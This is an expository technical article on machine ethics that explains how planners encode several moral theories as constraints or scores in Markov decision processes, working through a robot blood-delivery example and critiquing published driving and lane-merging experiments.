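# Planning under moral uncertainty with several encoded ethical theories

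## Several moral theories in one planning agent: the problem and its terms

Planning under moral uncertainty is a problem in machine ethics, the field that studies how to bring moral considerations into the decisions of artificial agents. It arises when designers want an automated planner to behave ethically but do not know which moral theory is right. A utilitarian holds that the best act is the one that produces the most well-being. A deontologist judges acts by whether they comply with certain duties, such as the duty not to lie, and may refuse to lie even to save a life. A designer can encode one such theory, or encode several and add a procedure for choosing a single course of action when the theories conflict, though most of the difficulty lies in that procedure.

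Existing practice offers little help in choosing a single theory. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, found no consensus on which theory suits which domain, or which programming technique suits which theory.

### What a planner does

The usual model of step-by-step choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). In an invented example, a robot has to carry urgently needed blood to a hospital, and the shortest route crosses a private garden.

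An MDP has a set of states and a set of actions. In the robot's case a state records where the robot is, how long it has been under way and whether it has asked anybody for permission to cross. The actions are to drive on, to turn, to ring a bell. Transition probabilities, written T(s, a, s′), give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′, since traffic may block a road and nobody may answer the bell. A reward R(s, a, s′) attaches a number to each such step, say −1 for every minute on the way. A policy π is a rule that names an action for every state. The standard way to grade a policy, which Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein also use in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (2021), is by its expected discounted value:

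V^π(s) = Σ_s′ T(s, π(s), s′) · [R(s, π(s), s′) + γ V^π(s′)]

The value of a state is the reward of the next step plus the discounted value of the state that follows, averaged over the possible next states. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 on the first step and as 8.1 two steps later. An optimal policy has the highest value from every state. A planner computes one from known probabilities and rewards, while a reinforcement learner works towards one by trial and error, without knowing the probabilities beforehand.

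Even the discount factor γ has moral content, because it sets how much the future counts relative to the present. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) point out in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* that different theories might imply different discounting, although their experiments use short episodes and no discounting.

So far the robot has a reason to hurry but no reason to stay out of the garden. Encoding a moral theory means putting its verdicts into a form the planner can compute with, usually a score or a test. Ecoffet and Lehman use scores. They replace the MDP's reward function with one function W_i(s, a, s′) for each theory i, which gives the worth of each step according to that theory. The best policy according to theory i alone is the one with the highest expected sum of W_i. Svegliato and colleagues use a test. They keep the reward function for the task and add a moral principle,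 a function that labels a whole policy moral or immoral. A duty not to trespass could become a penalty of 10 for entering the garden without permission, or a test that a policy fails if it has any chance of entering.

A theory's wording does not determine whether it is encoded as a score or a test. Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics read like prohibitions, yet Vanderelst and Winfield, whose experiment Nallur describes, gave them to a robot as penalties, with the largest for breaking the first law and the smallest for breaking the third. Nallur notes that a small coding error could then reverse the robot's priorities. Neither form captures everything philosophers mean by a theory. Svegliato and colleagues describe their own encodings as simplified and say they chose them to keep the computation tractable.

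### Moral uncertainty, uncertain outcomes and disagreement

The transition probabilities already represent uncertainty about outcomes, such as whether the road will be clear. The standard way to handle this uncertainty is to take expectations, as the formula for V does, but even that is open to moral dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, maximizing expected utility may give implausible weight to tiny probabilities of enormous stakes, and it may be hard to reconcile with absolute moral constraints.

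Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what morality requires, and better traffic data would not reduce it. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who has £20 and could either eat out or pay for bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice knows all the relevant facts about what the money would do, but she does not know what she ought to do because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

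A credence is a degree of belief in a moral theory, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. The credences across all the theories sum to 1. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons a theory gives for choosing an option, and each function W_i above measures it for one theory. Some theories only rank options from best to worst. Others also specify the size of the gaps, so that one option can be slightly worse than the best and another much worse. Even then, the numbers usually have no natural unit. They would still represent the same theory if all of them were multiplied by 7, or if 100 were added to each.

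MacAskill and colleagues use a pair of cases about a doctor, Susan, to argue against simply acting on the theory one finds most likely. In one case, her patient has one of two conditions, each equally likely. Drug A cures the first condition but kills a patient who has the second, drug C does the reverse, and drug B almost cures both. Giving drug B is the sensible choice, even though Susan knows it is not the best drug for either condition.

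In the companion case, Susan knows all the facts. She has one vial of medicine and two dying patients, a human called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. Giving Anne all of it produces 50 units of welfare for her, giving Charlotte all of it produces 100 for her, and splitting it produces 49 for each. Susan has a credence of 0.5 in the view that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and 0.5 in the view that it counts as much as a human's. If it counts for nothing, treating only Anne scores 50, splitting scores 49 and treating only Charlotte scores 0. If it counts in full, the scores are 50, 98 and 100. Splitting is best on neither view, but each of the other options has an even chance of being gravely wrong. An agent that always followed its most likely theory could never choose a middle option like this.

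Some philosophers reject the analogy between the two cases. Brian Weatherson argues that there is no separate "ought" for the morally uncertain, only what the correct theory requires, and that caring about rightness as such, instead of the people an act affects, is a kind of fetish. MacAskill and colleagues reply that "ought" has more than one sense. Both of Susan's theories condemn splitting the vial, so in one sense she ought not to split it. Yet concluding that she should split it gives her no reason to revise her belief in either theory, as it would if "ought" had only one sense. MacAskill and colleagues add that someone can care about right and wrong and also care about the patients. However this debate is settled for people, a programmer must still specify what a planner does when its theories conflict, and a program cannot execute the instruction "follow the correct theory".

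Disagreement among stakeholders is a separate problem from uncertainty. The hospital, the owner of the garden and the patient's family may each be sure of their moral views and still disagree. The question is then whose view should count, and for how much. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, distinguish uncertainty about the world, moral uncertainty and the pooling of many people's judgements. They also warn that a designer who polls people still has to do moral philosophy, since somebody must decide who counts as a stakeholder and which voting rule to use.

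In practice, moral uncertainty and disagreement are often mixed. Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, leave the choice of theories to the owners, regulators or affected people who must approve a system, and expect conflict or uncertainty to remain among the approved theories. Ecoffet and Lehman allow credences to come from either the designer's beliefs or a survey of stakeholders. *Computer Says I Don't Know* (2021) uses a framework for moral uncertainty to represent groups in society with different moral preferences. The arithmetic can be the same in each case, but a credence of 0.6 is a degree of belief that should change in response to a good argument, whereas a 60 per cent share in a survey is the proportion of respondents who hold a view. A designer who uses that share to determine the robot's actions needs some principle of fair representation.

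### Why sequences matter

Susan makes one choice from a list of three. Options in the philosophical literature are mostly like hers, whole courses of action listed with their consequences. MacAskill and colleagues do let an option be a plan, so their definitions allow sequences of actions. But as Ecoffet and Lehman observe, an artificial agent acts in small steps and cannot pick a whole possible world. Each step affects both what happens and which moral choices come up later.

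In the blood delivery, driving up to the garden gate harms no one and breaks no rule, but it uses up minutes and can leave trespass as the only quick way forward. An agent that judged each step separately would not detect this problem until it reached the gate. Svegliato and colleagues criticize ethical governors, modules that check each action just before a robot performs it, for this reason. They argue that a governor considers only the immediate reaction, while a planner can evaluate the entire route before the robot sets out.

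Kolker and colleagues give the example of Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin. He can wait two hours for his next delivery or take some from his neighbour's house. If he waits, he has a 0.4 chance of surviving each hour, so his chance of surviving both is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. A planner that looked only one hour ahead would put his chance at 0.4.

In a sequence of choices, unlike a one-off choice, the moral worth of a step depends on what the agent will do afterwards, which in turn depends on the compromise among all its theories. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore define Q_i(s, a) as the expected discounted sum of W_i from action a onward, assuming the agent follows the compromise policy after that action. For example, on a duty-based theory, driving up to the gate is harmless if the robot will turn back there, but bad if it will drive straight across under the compromise policy.

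Planning also increases the number of options. Even with ten states and three actions in each, a planner has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 policies that name one action per state. That is too many to evaluate by hand under each theory, so the theories have to be written as formulas that score steps or test policies.

### The blood-delivery example

To make the mechanisms easier to compare, suppose the planner has narrowed the invented case to three policies. Under *Cross*, the robot goes through the private garden without permission. Under *Ask*, it asks permission and crosses after getting an answer that may not be valid consent. Under *Detour*, it takes the road, and the blood arrives late. A harm-based theory scores the policies by how the delay affects the patient, and a duty-based theory scores them by whether the robot respects the owner's rights.

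| Policy | Harm-based theory | Duty-based theory |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cross | 0 | −10 |
| Ask | −2 | −1 |
| Detour | −10 | 0 |

Zero marks the best policy in each column, and lower numbers are worse. Within a column, the numbers show how the policies rank and how far apart they are. The table does not specify the credences or whether 10 points of harm weigh as much as 10 points of broken duty. Like the split vial, *Ask* is not the best option under either theory but is close to the best under both.

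### Four families of mechanism, and where the idea came from

A planner can treat its theories as constraints, discarding every policy that fails a theory's test and choosing the best of the rest by its ordinary reward. Svegliato and colleagues do this with one theory at a time. For conflicts between stakeholders, they suggest combining several theories, so that a policy must pass all the tests. A planner can also weight each theory's choiceworthiness scores by its credence in that theory and add them up, but only if the scores share a common scale. Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that utilitarianism and deontology have one. They propose voting rules that give each theory influence in proportion to its credence, whatever the units of its scores, although one of these rules is a weighted sum of rescaled scores.

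Kolker and colleagues build on hypothetical retrospection, a procedure from the philosopher Sven-Ove Hansson. Their planner evaluates a decision in retrospect from each possible outcome, checking whether another choice would foreseeably have avoided a wrong. If so, reproach is justified. The planner selects the policy with the lowest probability of ending in justified reproach.

Catholic theologians, among them Bartolomé de Medina in 1577 and Alphonsus Liguori in 1755, were already debating what to do when Church authorities differed on a moral matter. According to Sepielli's *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2006), the first sustained discussion of action under uncertainty between moral theories came only with Lockhart's *Moral uncertainty and its consequences* (2000). Lockhart concluded that an agent unsure which theory is right should maximize expected moral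 rightness, and he applied his principles to abortion, medical confidentiality and obligations to the poor. Sepielli objected that one of these principles treats theories equally even when they have different amounts of rightness at stake, an early form of the problem of comparing scales across theories.

In his 2014 doctoral thesis, William MacAskill asked how to compare scores across moral theories, and how to combine theories that give scores with theories that only rank options. Much of his 2020 book with Bykvist and Ord grew out of the thesis. Kyle Bogosian applied moral uncertainty to machines in 2017. He argued that attempts to program moral reasoning had not dealt satisfactorily with disagreement among moral philosophers, and that machines should be designed to be fundamentally uncertain about morality. In 2021, Ecoffet and Lehman extended the idea to reinforcement learning, which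 introduced the problem of handling sequences of decisions. In 2025, Kolker and colleagues presented a planner that handles several theories and uncertain outcomes together.

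## One theory as a constraint on policies

Svegliato and colleagues call their design an ethically compliant autonomous system. It has three parts. A decision-making model D describes the task and nothing else; for the blood robot it is the MDP with its map, its traffic and its reward for speed. An ethical context E holds whatever facts the chosen theory needs, such as a list of places the robot may not enter. The third part is the moral principle ρ, the pass-or-fail test on whole policies. The planner then has one problem to solve:

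maximize V^π over all policies π, subject to ρ(π)

The reward has no influence on which policies pass. However many minutes the garden route saves, a policy that fails stays out.

Engineers more often adjust a robot's reward function to make it behave ethically. Svegliato and colleagues object that a small change to the reward can cause a large, unexpected change in behaviour. They also object that combining task time and ethical violations in a single number sets an exchange rate between them, which the designer may never have examined. The closest predecessor they know of, a planner that Kasenberg and Scheutz published in 2018, also considers whole sequences of actions. But it weighs norms against the task with real numbers, which Svegliato and colleagues think rules out any guarantee of ethical behaviour.

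### A policy as a table of visits

A test on whole policies is of little use if the planner has to try policies one at a time. Svegliato and colleagues avoid this by writing the MDP as a linear program, an optimization problem in which the objective and the constraints are all weighted sums of the unknowns. Standard algorithms such as the simplex method solve linear programs exactly. An MDP has two such forms. The primal form has one unknown per state, the state's value. The dual form has one unknown per pair of state and action, the occupancy measure μ(s, a), which is the discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s:

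maximize Σ_s Σ_a μ(s, a) Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) R(s, a, s′)

subject to

Σ_a μ(s′, a) = d(s′) + γ Σ_s Σ_a T(s, a, s′) μ(s, a), for every state s′

μ(s, a) ≥ 0, for every s and a

c(μ)

Here d(s′) is the probability of starting in s′. The equation is bookkeeping: visits to a state equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from other steps. The last line, c(μ), is the moral principle rewritten in terms of occupancy measures. (Svegliato and colleagues print the objective without the factor T(s, a, s′), which would count the reward of every conceivable next state as though it were certain to follow. The version above is the standard one.)

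A cut-down blood delivery shows how the program works. The robot starts at the garden gate and can enter the garden or take the road. From the garden it reaches the hospital in one more step, at a cost of 4. On the road each step costs 6, and after each step the robot has a 0.5 chance of still being stuck in traffic. At the hospital it stays put at no cost. With γ = 0.9, the two routes have these occupancy measures:

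| State and action | Garden route | Road route |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gate, enter garden | 1 | 0 |
| Gate, take road | 0 | 1 |
| Garden, drive on | 0.9 | 0 |
| Road, drive on | 0 | 1.64 |
| Hospital, stay | 8.1 | 7.36 |

An occupancy measure can exceed 1 because it is not a probability. Each column adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10. The garden route is worth 0.9 × (−4) = −3.6, and the road route is worth 1.64 × (−6), or about −9.82. Without a moral constraint, the robot therefore crosses the garden.

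Svegliato and colleagues argue that any moral principle has an equivalent constraint on μ, because the planner can recover the policy from the table. The probability of action a in state s is μ(s, a) divided by the total for s. If the constraint is a weighted sum of the μ's, the problem remains a linear program. But the table doesn't show what the policy would do in a state it never visits, because the division there is 0/0. This causes several of the mismatches below between a principle and its constraint.

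The loss of task value that a principle causes is its price of morality:

ψ = max over s of |V^πρ(s) − V^π*(s)|

where πρ is the best policy that passes the test and π* is the best policy overall. In *An Integrated Approach to Moral Autonomous Systems* (2020), a short forerunner by the same three researchers, a simulated robot crosses a library under a duty to be quiet and a duty to keep its distance from people. It takes a longer path, at a price of 12.7, or 15.2 per cent.

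### Forbidden states

Divine command theory holds that an act is right or wrong because a divine being commands or forbids it. Svegliato and colleagues encode it as a set F of forbidden states. A policy passes if it never takes an action with any chance of leading into one:

ρ(π): T(s, π(s), f) = 0, for every state s and every f in F

c(μ): T(s, a, f) · μ(s, a) = 0, for every s, a and f

If the garden is forbidden, the constraint sets μ(gate, enter garden) to zero. The robot takes the road, and the price of morality is 9.82 − 3.6 = 6.22. The constraint also rules out any action that might end in the garden, even if the chance is one in a million.

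The principle is stricter than the constraint because it covers every state, while the constraint applies only to states where μ is above zero. Suppose the map also has an icy lane behind the garden, where every action carries a small risk of sliding through the hedge. A policy must assign an action to every state, including the lane, so the principle as printed makes every policy immoral, even one that never enters the lane. The linear program still returns the road route, because that route doesn't visit the lane.

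The constraint is the more sensible reading for most purposes, but its guarantee is weaker because it holds only from the expected starting points onward. If the map is wrong and the robot ends up in the lane, the solution contains no action for it. The guarantee would cover every state if d gave each one some chance of being the start, but in the driving simulations d puts all the probability on a single location. The price of morality has a related difficulty because it is a maximum over all states, so someone must fill in the missing actions before calculating it.

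### Duties with a tolerance

W. D. Ross held in 1930 that people have several basic duties, which can conflict, and that none of them is absolute. Svegliato and colleagues give each neglected duty δ in a state s′ a penalty φ(δ, s′) and limit the expected total to a tolerance τ:

J^π(s) = Σ_s′ T(s, π(s), s′) · [Σ_δ φ(δ, s′) + J^π(s′)]

ρ(π): Σ_s d(s) J^π(s) ≤ τ

c(μ): Σ_s Σ_a μ(s, a) Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) Σ_δ φ(δ, s′) ≤ τ

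The inner sums run over the duties that the agent neglects in s′. Suppose the penalty for trespassing in the garden is 10 and the tolerance is 6. The constraint becomes 10 · μ(gate, enter garden) ≤ 6, and the best solution sets this occupancy to 0.6. The robot therefore chooses at random at the gate and crosses the garden on six trips in ten. The price of morality falls from 6.22 to 2.49.

The planner uses up the whole tolerance whenever neglecting a duty saves time, and few people who believe in a duty not to trespass would recognize that duty in this behaviour. Because the penalties are added together, the test also weighs the duties against one another at rates the designer has fixed, although the framework keeps such weighing out of the reward.

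The two formulas also treat later penalties differently, because μ is discounted and J is not. A policy that neglects a duty with penalty 4 on its first and eleventh steps has a total penalty of 8 under the principle. Under the constraint, at γ = 0.9, the second lapse counts for only 4 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 1.4, so the total is 5.4. With a tolerance of 6, the policy satisfies the constraint but violates the principle. To apply the principle as written, a designer would need an undiscounted program, which works only if the penalties eventually stop.

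Turning the solution into a policy can also break the constraint. Svegliato and colleagues allow either the random policy or a deterministic one that always takes the action with the largest occupancy. In the example, the deterministic policy enters the garden every time and incurs a penalty of 10, which exceeds the tolerance of 6.

### Exemplars

Virtue ethics, in its encoded form, judges an action by whether a virtuous person would do it in a similar situation. The ethical context is a set M of moral trajectories, records of the states an exemplar passed through and the actions the exemplar took. The function α(s, a) is true if at least one trajectory contains action a in state s:

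ρ(π): α(s, π(s)) is true, for every state s

c(μ): μ(s, a) ≤ [α(s, a)], for every s and a

The square brackets stand for 1 if α is true and 0 if it is false. A limit of 0 bars any action without a precedent, as intended, but a limit of 1 is too low for some actions that have one. Suppose an exemplar took the road to the hospital and stayed there. The exemplar's own policy has occupancies of 1.64 on the road and 7.36 at the hospital, so it fails the constraint derived from it. Replacing the limit of 1 with 1/(1 − γ), the largest value an occupancy can take, would fix this. The simulations did produce policies under virtue ethics, so the software presumably implements something other than the printed constraint.

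The difference between all states and visited states also matters more here. As printed, the principle requires a policy to have a precedent in every state, but exemplars have usually not entered every state. A single state that no exemplar entered makes the whole problem unrealizable.

### Encodings that model other people

None of these encodings contains a model of anybody else's welfare. Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, added three that do. A moral community is the set of agents whose interests count in the decision. For each modelled member i the designer supplies a set of states S_i and a value function V_i, which measures how well off the member is in each state. Two of the encodings also need a correspondence function p_i(s, s_i), the probability that member i is in state s_i when the robot is in s. They need an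 impact function f_i(s, s′, s_i, s_i′) as well, the probability that the robot's move from s to s′ moves member i from s_i to s_i′. From these the planner computes how well off each member can expect to be now, and after the robot takes action a:

Now_i(s) = Σ_s_i p_i(s, s_i) V_i(s_i)

After_i(s, a) = Σ_s_i p_i(s, s_i) Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) Σ_s_i′ f_i(s, s′, s_i, s_i′) V_i(s_i′)

The Golden Rule, treating others as one would want to be treated, becomes a limit on each member's loss, so Now_i(s) − After_i(s, π(s)) must be at most τ for every member i in every state s. Act utilitarianism requires the chosen action in every state to bring the sum Σ_i After_i(s, a) to within τ of the highest total any action could reach.

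The utilitarian test and the Golden Rule give different results in a made-up case with three other drivers. Driving on makes the first driver 2 units worse off and the other two 1 and 1.5 units better off. Giving way changes nothing for anyone. With a tolerance of zero, the utilitarian test permits only driving on, because the total rises by 0.5. The Golden Rule with a tolerance of 1 permits only giving way, because the first driver's loss of 2 exceeds the tolerance.

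The planner can calculate these quantities before it solves anything, so both principles reduce to a list of banned state-action pairs, each with μ(s, a) = 0. In the earlier paper, Svegliato and colleagues said utilitarianism might need a nonlinear constraint. Nashed and colleagues keep the constraint linear by fixing the other agents' values in advance, which in their driving example come from a policy computed without any moral constraint. As a result, the utilitarian test covers only one step before relying on a fixed estimate, so it doesn't account for how a car's later courtesy would affect other drivers. Their moral community also includes only the other vehicles, so the utilitarian sum leaves out the delay to the car's own passengers, which Bentham and Mill would have counted.

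John Rawls's veil of ignorance asks people to choose as if they did not know their own circumstances. To encode this, the designer marks some features of a state as veiled, such as which lane a car is in. Two states match if they agree on everything else. Wherever the robot's state s matches another agent's state s_i, the principle requires |V^π(s) − V_i(s_i)| ≤ τ, so the robot's prospects must be within τ of those of any agent that differs from it only in the veiled features.

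Nashed and colleagues add the veil constraint to the primal program, where it does not do what the principle describes. The primal program minimizes Σ_s d(s) V_s, subject to V_s being at least Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′)[R(s, a, s′) + γ V_s′] for every action, so any solution has values at least as high as the best that the task allows. The veil constraint compares those values with the other agents' values, but does not constrain the value of the policy the robot will follow. If the robot is doing too well compared with the others, the program cannot pick a slower policy to even things out, so it has no solution.

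### Driving simulations and a study of seven experts

Svegliato and colleagues tested the three encodings of their own paper on a simulated car crossing a city of streets, county roads and highways, with speed limits of 25, 45 and 75 miles per hour. The car can drive at the limit, 10 above it or 10 below it. It meets light pedestrian traffic with probability 0.8 and heavy traffic with probability 0.2, and its reward depends on journey time. The prices of morality, as percentages of the value of the unconstrained policy, were as follows for three routes:

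| Encoding and setting | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Divine command: no high speed | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Divine command: also no normal speed in heavy traffic | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Duties, tolerance 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Duties, tolerance 6 | 11.96 | 11.80 | 21.37 |
| Duties, tolerance 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| Virtue: cautious exemplars | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
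| Virtue: cautious and proactive exemplars | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

Proactive exemplars avoid the school and the college as well as highways. On task 2, this detour nearly doubled the trip's cost compared with the unconstrained route.

The loss in performance depends as much on the settings within a theory as on the theory itself, so the table doesn't show that virtue generally reduces performance more than duty does. The stricter divine-command setting and the cautious exemplars even produce identical losses on all three tasks, because forbidding normal speed in heavy traffic and copying drivers who slow down in heavy traffic leave the same fastest behaviour available.

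The last row does not fit the printed formula. Under the formula, an action is permitted if any exemplar has taken it, so adding exemplars can only permit more actions. A car that may copy either the cautious or the proactive drivers could still take the highway at normal speed, as the cautious ones do. Yet the simulated car avoided highways altogether, and Svegliato and colleagues report that the price of morality rises with more moral trajectories. The experiment would make sense if the exemplars were only the drivers who were both cautious and proactive, not all drivers in either group.

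Under the duty encoding with tolerance 9, the car drove at high speed in light traffic on its first road with some probability, and kept to its duties afterwards. This is the same randomized spending of a budget as in the garden example. The simulations confirm that the solver finds fast policies within the limits it receives, but the researchers judged whether those limits amount to ethical driving when they wrote them.

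Their user study tested whether the framework helps the people who write such limits. Seven experts in planning and robotics, experienced with MDPs but not with ethics, each did two tasks in random order, programming a car to meet a set of requirements. The car could drive at high speed in light traffic, or at normal speed in heavy traffic, at most once in expectation, and it could never drive at high speed in heavy traffic. In one task the experts edited the reward function, and in the other they filled in the duties, penalties and tolerance. With the duty encoding, every policy was optimal and had exactly one violation, which the requirements allowed. Most policies from the edited rewards either broke the limit or were slower than necessary. Development took a mean of 24 minutes with duties and 45 with rewards.

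The result is plausible but narrow. Svegliato and colleagues report no spread or significance test for the times, and seven people are too few to estimate how much time was saved. The requirements also suited their tool. "At most once in expectation" is a cap on an expected total, so an expert using duties could enter it almost directly, while an expert editing rewards had to search for a penalty that produced it. A requirement in the form "a minute's delay is worth so much risk" might have favored the experts editing rewards. The experts were also implementing requirements that someone else had chosen.

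### Two lanes merging into one

Nashed and colleagues compared their three encodings on a simpler problem, in which two lanes of cars merge into one. A car with right of way can let another car in (ALLOW) or drive on (CONTINUE). Every car loses 1 point per time step until it reaches the single lane, and without a moral constraint the car always continues. The policies come from an instance with two positions per lane, which Nashed and colleagues consider large enough to illustrate the differences. They varied the tolerance and recorded which kind of policy resulted:

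| Encoding | Unrealizable | Always ALLOW | Mixed | Always CONTINUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | never | 0 to 1.80 | 1.80 to 3.80 | from 3.80 |
| Golden Rule | never | never | 0 to 0.48 | from 0.48 |
| Golden Rule, with added accident risk | 0 to 0.50 | never | never | from 0.50 |
| Veil over lane | 0 to 1.69 | never | never | from 1.69 |
| Veil over whether the car is moving | 0 to 1.50 | never | never | from 1.50 |
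| Veil over both | 0 to 1.78 | never | never | from 1.78 |

Under the veil of ignorance, the planner found either no policy or the same policy as for a car without any ethics. We would expect this from a constraint that cannot lower the car's own value. Nashed and colleagues describe the encoding as often too restrictive, but the primal program offers a simpler explanation. They also mention that randomized policies are possible, though they report only deterministic ones.

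Tolerances cannot be compared across rows because they measure different things. For the utilitarian encoding, 1.80 is a shortfall in the total for all the other cars, while 0.48 under the Golden Rule is a loss to one of them. Raising the tolerance also does not trade ethics for efficiency smoothly. It sometimes changed the utilitarian policy without changing the price of morality, because task performance improved in some states but not in the one that set the maximum. Nashed and colleagues concede that it remains hard to predict which policy a given tolerance will produce.

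The most instructive test replaced the impact functions with uniform guesses, so the planner had no information about how its actions affected the other cars. Both the utilitarian and the Golden Rule planner then chose CONTINUE at every tolerance, including zero. For the utilitarian planner, all actions appeared to have the same effect on others, so they tied for best and the constraint banned nothing. It still had its formal guarantee of compliance, but it drove exactly like the car with no moral principle. With uniform correspondence functions, however, the Golden Rule was unrealizable up to a tolerance of 60.

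Modelling other agents also takes a lot of computation. With two actions, four other agents and 100 states for each agent, Nashed and colleagues' formula for the utilitarian constraint gives an upper bound of about 4.8 billion operations, and doubling all the state counts multiplies that by sixteen. The veil constraint with one veiled feature needs at most 120,000 operations. In practice, the program can skip most transitions because they are impossible, so problems of about this size took less than a second. The largest timing test had 14 agents with more than 1,700 states each. A real road also has pedestrians and cyclists, and someone has to write the value and impact functions for all of them.

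### When no policy passes

The utilitarian encoding always has a solution, since some action always has the highest total. Nashed and colleagues do not regard this as a clear advantage, because that action may still be terrible for someone and the planner will still choose it. When they added a risk of accidents to the merging problem, the Golden Rule encoding with a low tolerance returned no policy, because in at least one state every action endangered another driver too much. They count this as a benefit because it signals to engineers that they should rethink the design or ask whether a machine should do the job at all.

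That argument works when planning is done in advance, but a car that is already in traffic when its model changes cannot return "no policy", and the framework does not define a least bad option for it. The problem also gets worse as models become more realistic. *Bounded Morality* (2026), a theoretical paper on the computing demands of ethics, treats rules in much the same way, restricting the admissible plans and scoring all others minus infinity. It points out that admissible plans usually become scarcer as a model includes more people and a longer future, until none may be left. Adding a second theory's test can only shrink the set further.

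Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues (2023), in *Processus de décision markoviens éthiques*, raise the same objection, that inconsistent constraints may leave no ethical policy, and add that every new principle needs its own constraint. They rebuild divine command, duties and virtue from a shared set of moral values that actions promote or betray. In their English version, *Ethical Markov Decision Processes with Moral Worth as Rewards* (2024), the agent finds the policies that do the least harm and, among those, chooses the ones that do the most good. A least harmful policy exists even when a harmless one does not, so the agent always has a policy to follow, but it can no longer refuse to act when every policy is bad.

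### Work since 2025

The most similar recent work is Makarova and Abbas's *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025). They also maximize a task reward subject to a separate moral constraint, but they write the constraint in a logic of obligation and probability. A designer can require, for example, that with probability at least 0.5 the agent reaches its goal and avoids a pit on the way. A policy is feasible if the formula holds in the initial state, so the definition matches what the algorithm checks, without the gap between all states and visited ones. Their policies are deterministic, so the robot would not decide about the garden at random. Unlike the linear program, however, their algorithm does not guarantee the best solution. It improves a policy step by step and may stop at one that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. They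 have tested it on small sample problems and leave conflicts between norms for future work.

Other recent work looks at where the rules come from and when they apply. Morality.js, the software library of Svegliato and colleagues, has a usage example on npm's *morality* page that represents divine command theory as a list of three numbered squares on a grid, which someone still has to choose. Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett (2023), in *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making*, admit that expressive, effective and general rule sets are extremely hard to produce. Zhong, Song and Pagnucco (2025), in *Principles2Plan*, present a prototype in which a language model drafts rules from principles such as privacy, and a human expert reviews and ranks them before they go to a planner. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) applies social, legal and ethical rules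 while the system is running, which brings it closer to the ethical governors that Svegliato and colleagues wanted to replace.

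## Stacking several theories as constraints, or ranking them

The encodings in the previous section give the planner one theory at a time. For conflicts between stakeholders, Svegliato and colleagues suggest in their ethics statement that a designer could perhaps use several at once, by forming a conjunction of moral principles:

ρ(π) = ρ_1(π) ∧ ρ_2(π) ∧ … ∧ ρ_n(π)

The sign ∧ means "and", so a policy counts as moral only if it passes every test. The paper describes this idea in one sentence and reports no experiment on it, but its main consequences follow from the definition.

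If Π_i is the set of policies that pass test i, the planner may choose only from the intersection Π_1 ∩ … ∩ Π_n. The designer lists all the constraints in the linear program, which stays linear if each constraint is linear. The veil of ignorance, as Nashed and colleagues encode it, doesn't fit in the same list as their other two tests because it constrains state values instead of occupancy measures.

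In a conjunction, a theory with a credence of 0.01 excludes the same policies as it would with a credence of 0.99. The designer's doubts can affect only whether she includes a theory and how much tolerance she gives it. One advantage is that the theories need no common scale, because multiplying one theory's scores and its tolerance by 7 does not change which policies are allowed. Another is that listing a theory twice changes nothing, whereas two copies would count double in a simple vote. Giving each party a veto may be what the hospital and the owner of the garden want. It makes less sense for one designer who is unsure, because each theory she takes seriously enough to add, however unlikely she finds it, can only reduce what the robot may do.

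### The blood delivery under two tests

In the blood-delivery example, suppose each theory's test requires a policy to score within a certain tolerance of zero, the theory's best score:

| Tolerance for harm | Tolerance for duty | Policies that pass both tests |
|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 0 | none |
| 2 | 1 | Ask |
| 10 | 0 | Detour |
| 0 | 10 | Cross |
| 2 | 10 | Cross, Ask |
| 10 | 10 | Cross, Ask, Detour |

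With no tolerance, the harm test permits only *Cross* and the duty test permits only *Detour*, so no policy passes both. With a tolerance of 2 for harm and 1 for duty, both tests also permit *Ask*, which is then the only policy that passes both. A tolerance of 10 for either theory makes its test permit every policy, so the other theory alone determines the choice. Setting the tolerances at 10 for harm and 0 for duty therefore amounts to choosing the duty-based theory, whatever the designer's credences are.

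When several policies pass, the planner chooses the one with the highest task reward. With tolerances of 2 and 10, the robot crosses without permission because crossing is faster. *Ask* violates the duty far less, but this gives it no advantage because the tests are only pass or fail.

A randomized policy can pass every test even if each action it might take would fail one of them. Suppose the owner is away, so the robot cannot ask, and each test limits the expected shortfall to 5, much as the duty encoding limits an expected total. *Cross* falls 10 short on duty and *Detour* falls 10 short on harm, so both fail. A robot that chooses between them by a fair coin toss has an expected shortfall of 5 on each theory, so it passes both tests.

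### When the intersection is empty

When several theories are stacked as constraints, a policy must satisfy all of them, so if no policy can satisfy one theory, no policy is acceptable. One badly specified theory, such as a virtue encoding whose exemplars never entered some state, can therefore rule out every policy, even if the other theories could be satisfied together.

Theories that are each realizable can also conflict. In the earlier case with three other drivers, the utilitarian test with zero tolerance permitted only driving on, and the Golden Rule with a tolerance of 1 permitted only giving way. Both tests work by banning actions, so applying them together leaves no permitted action in that state.

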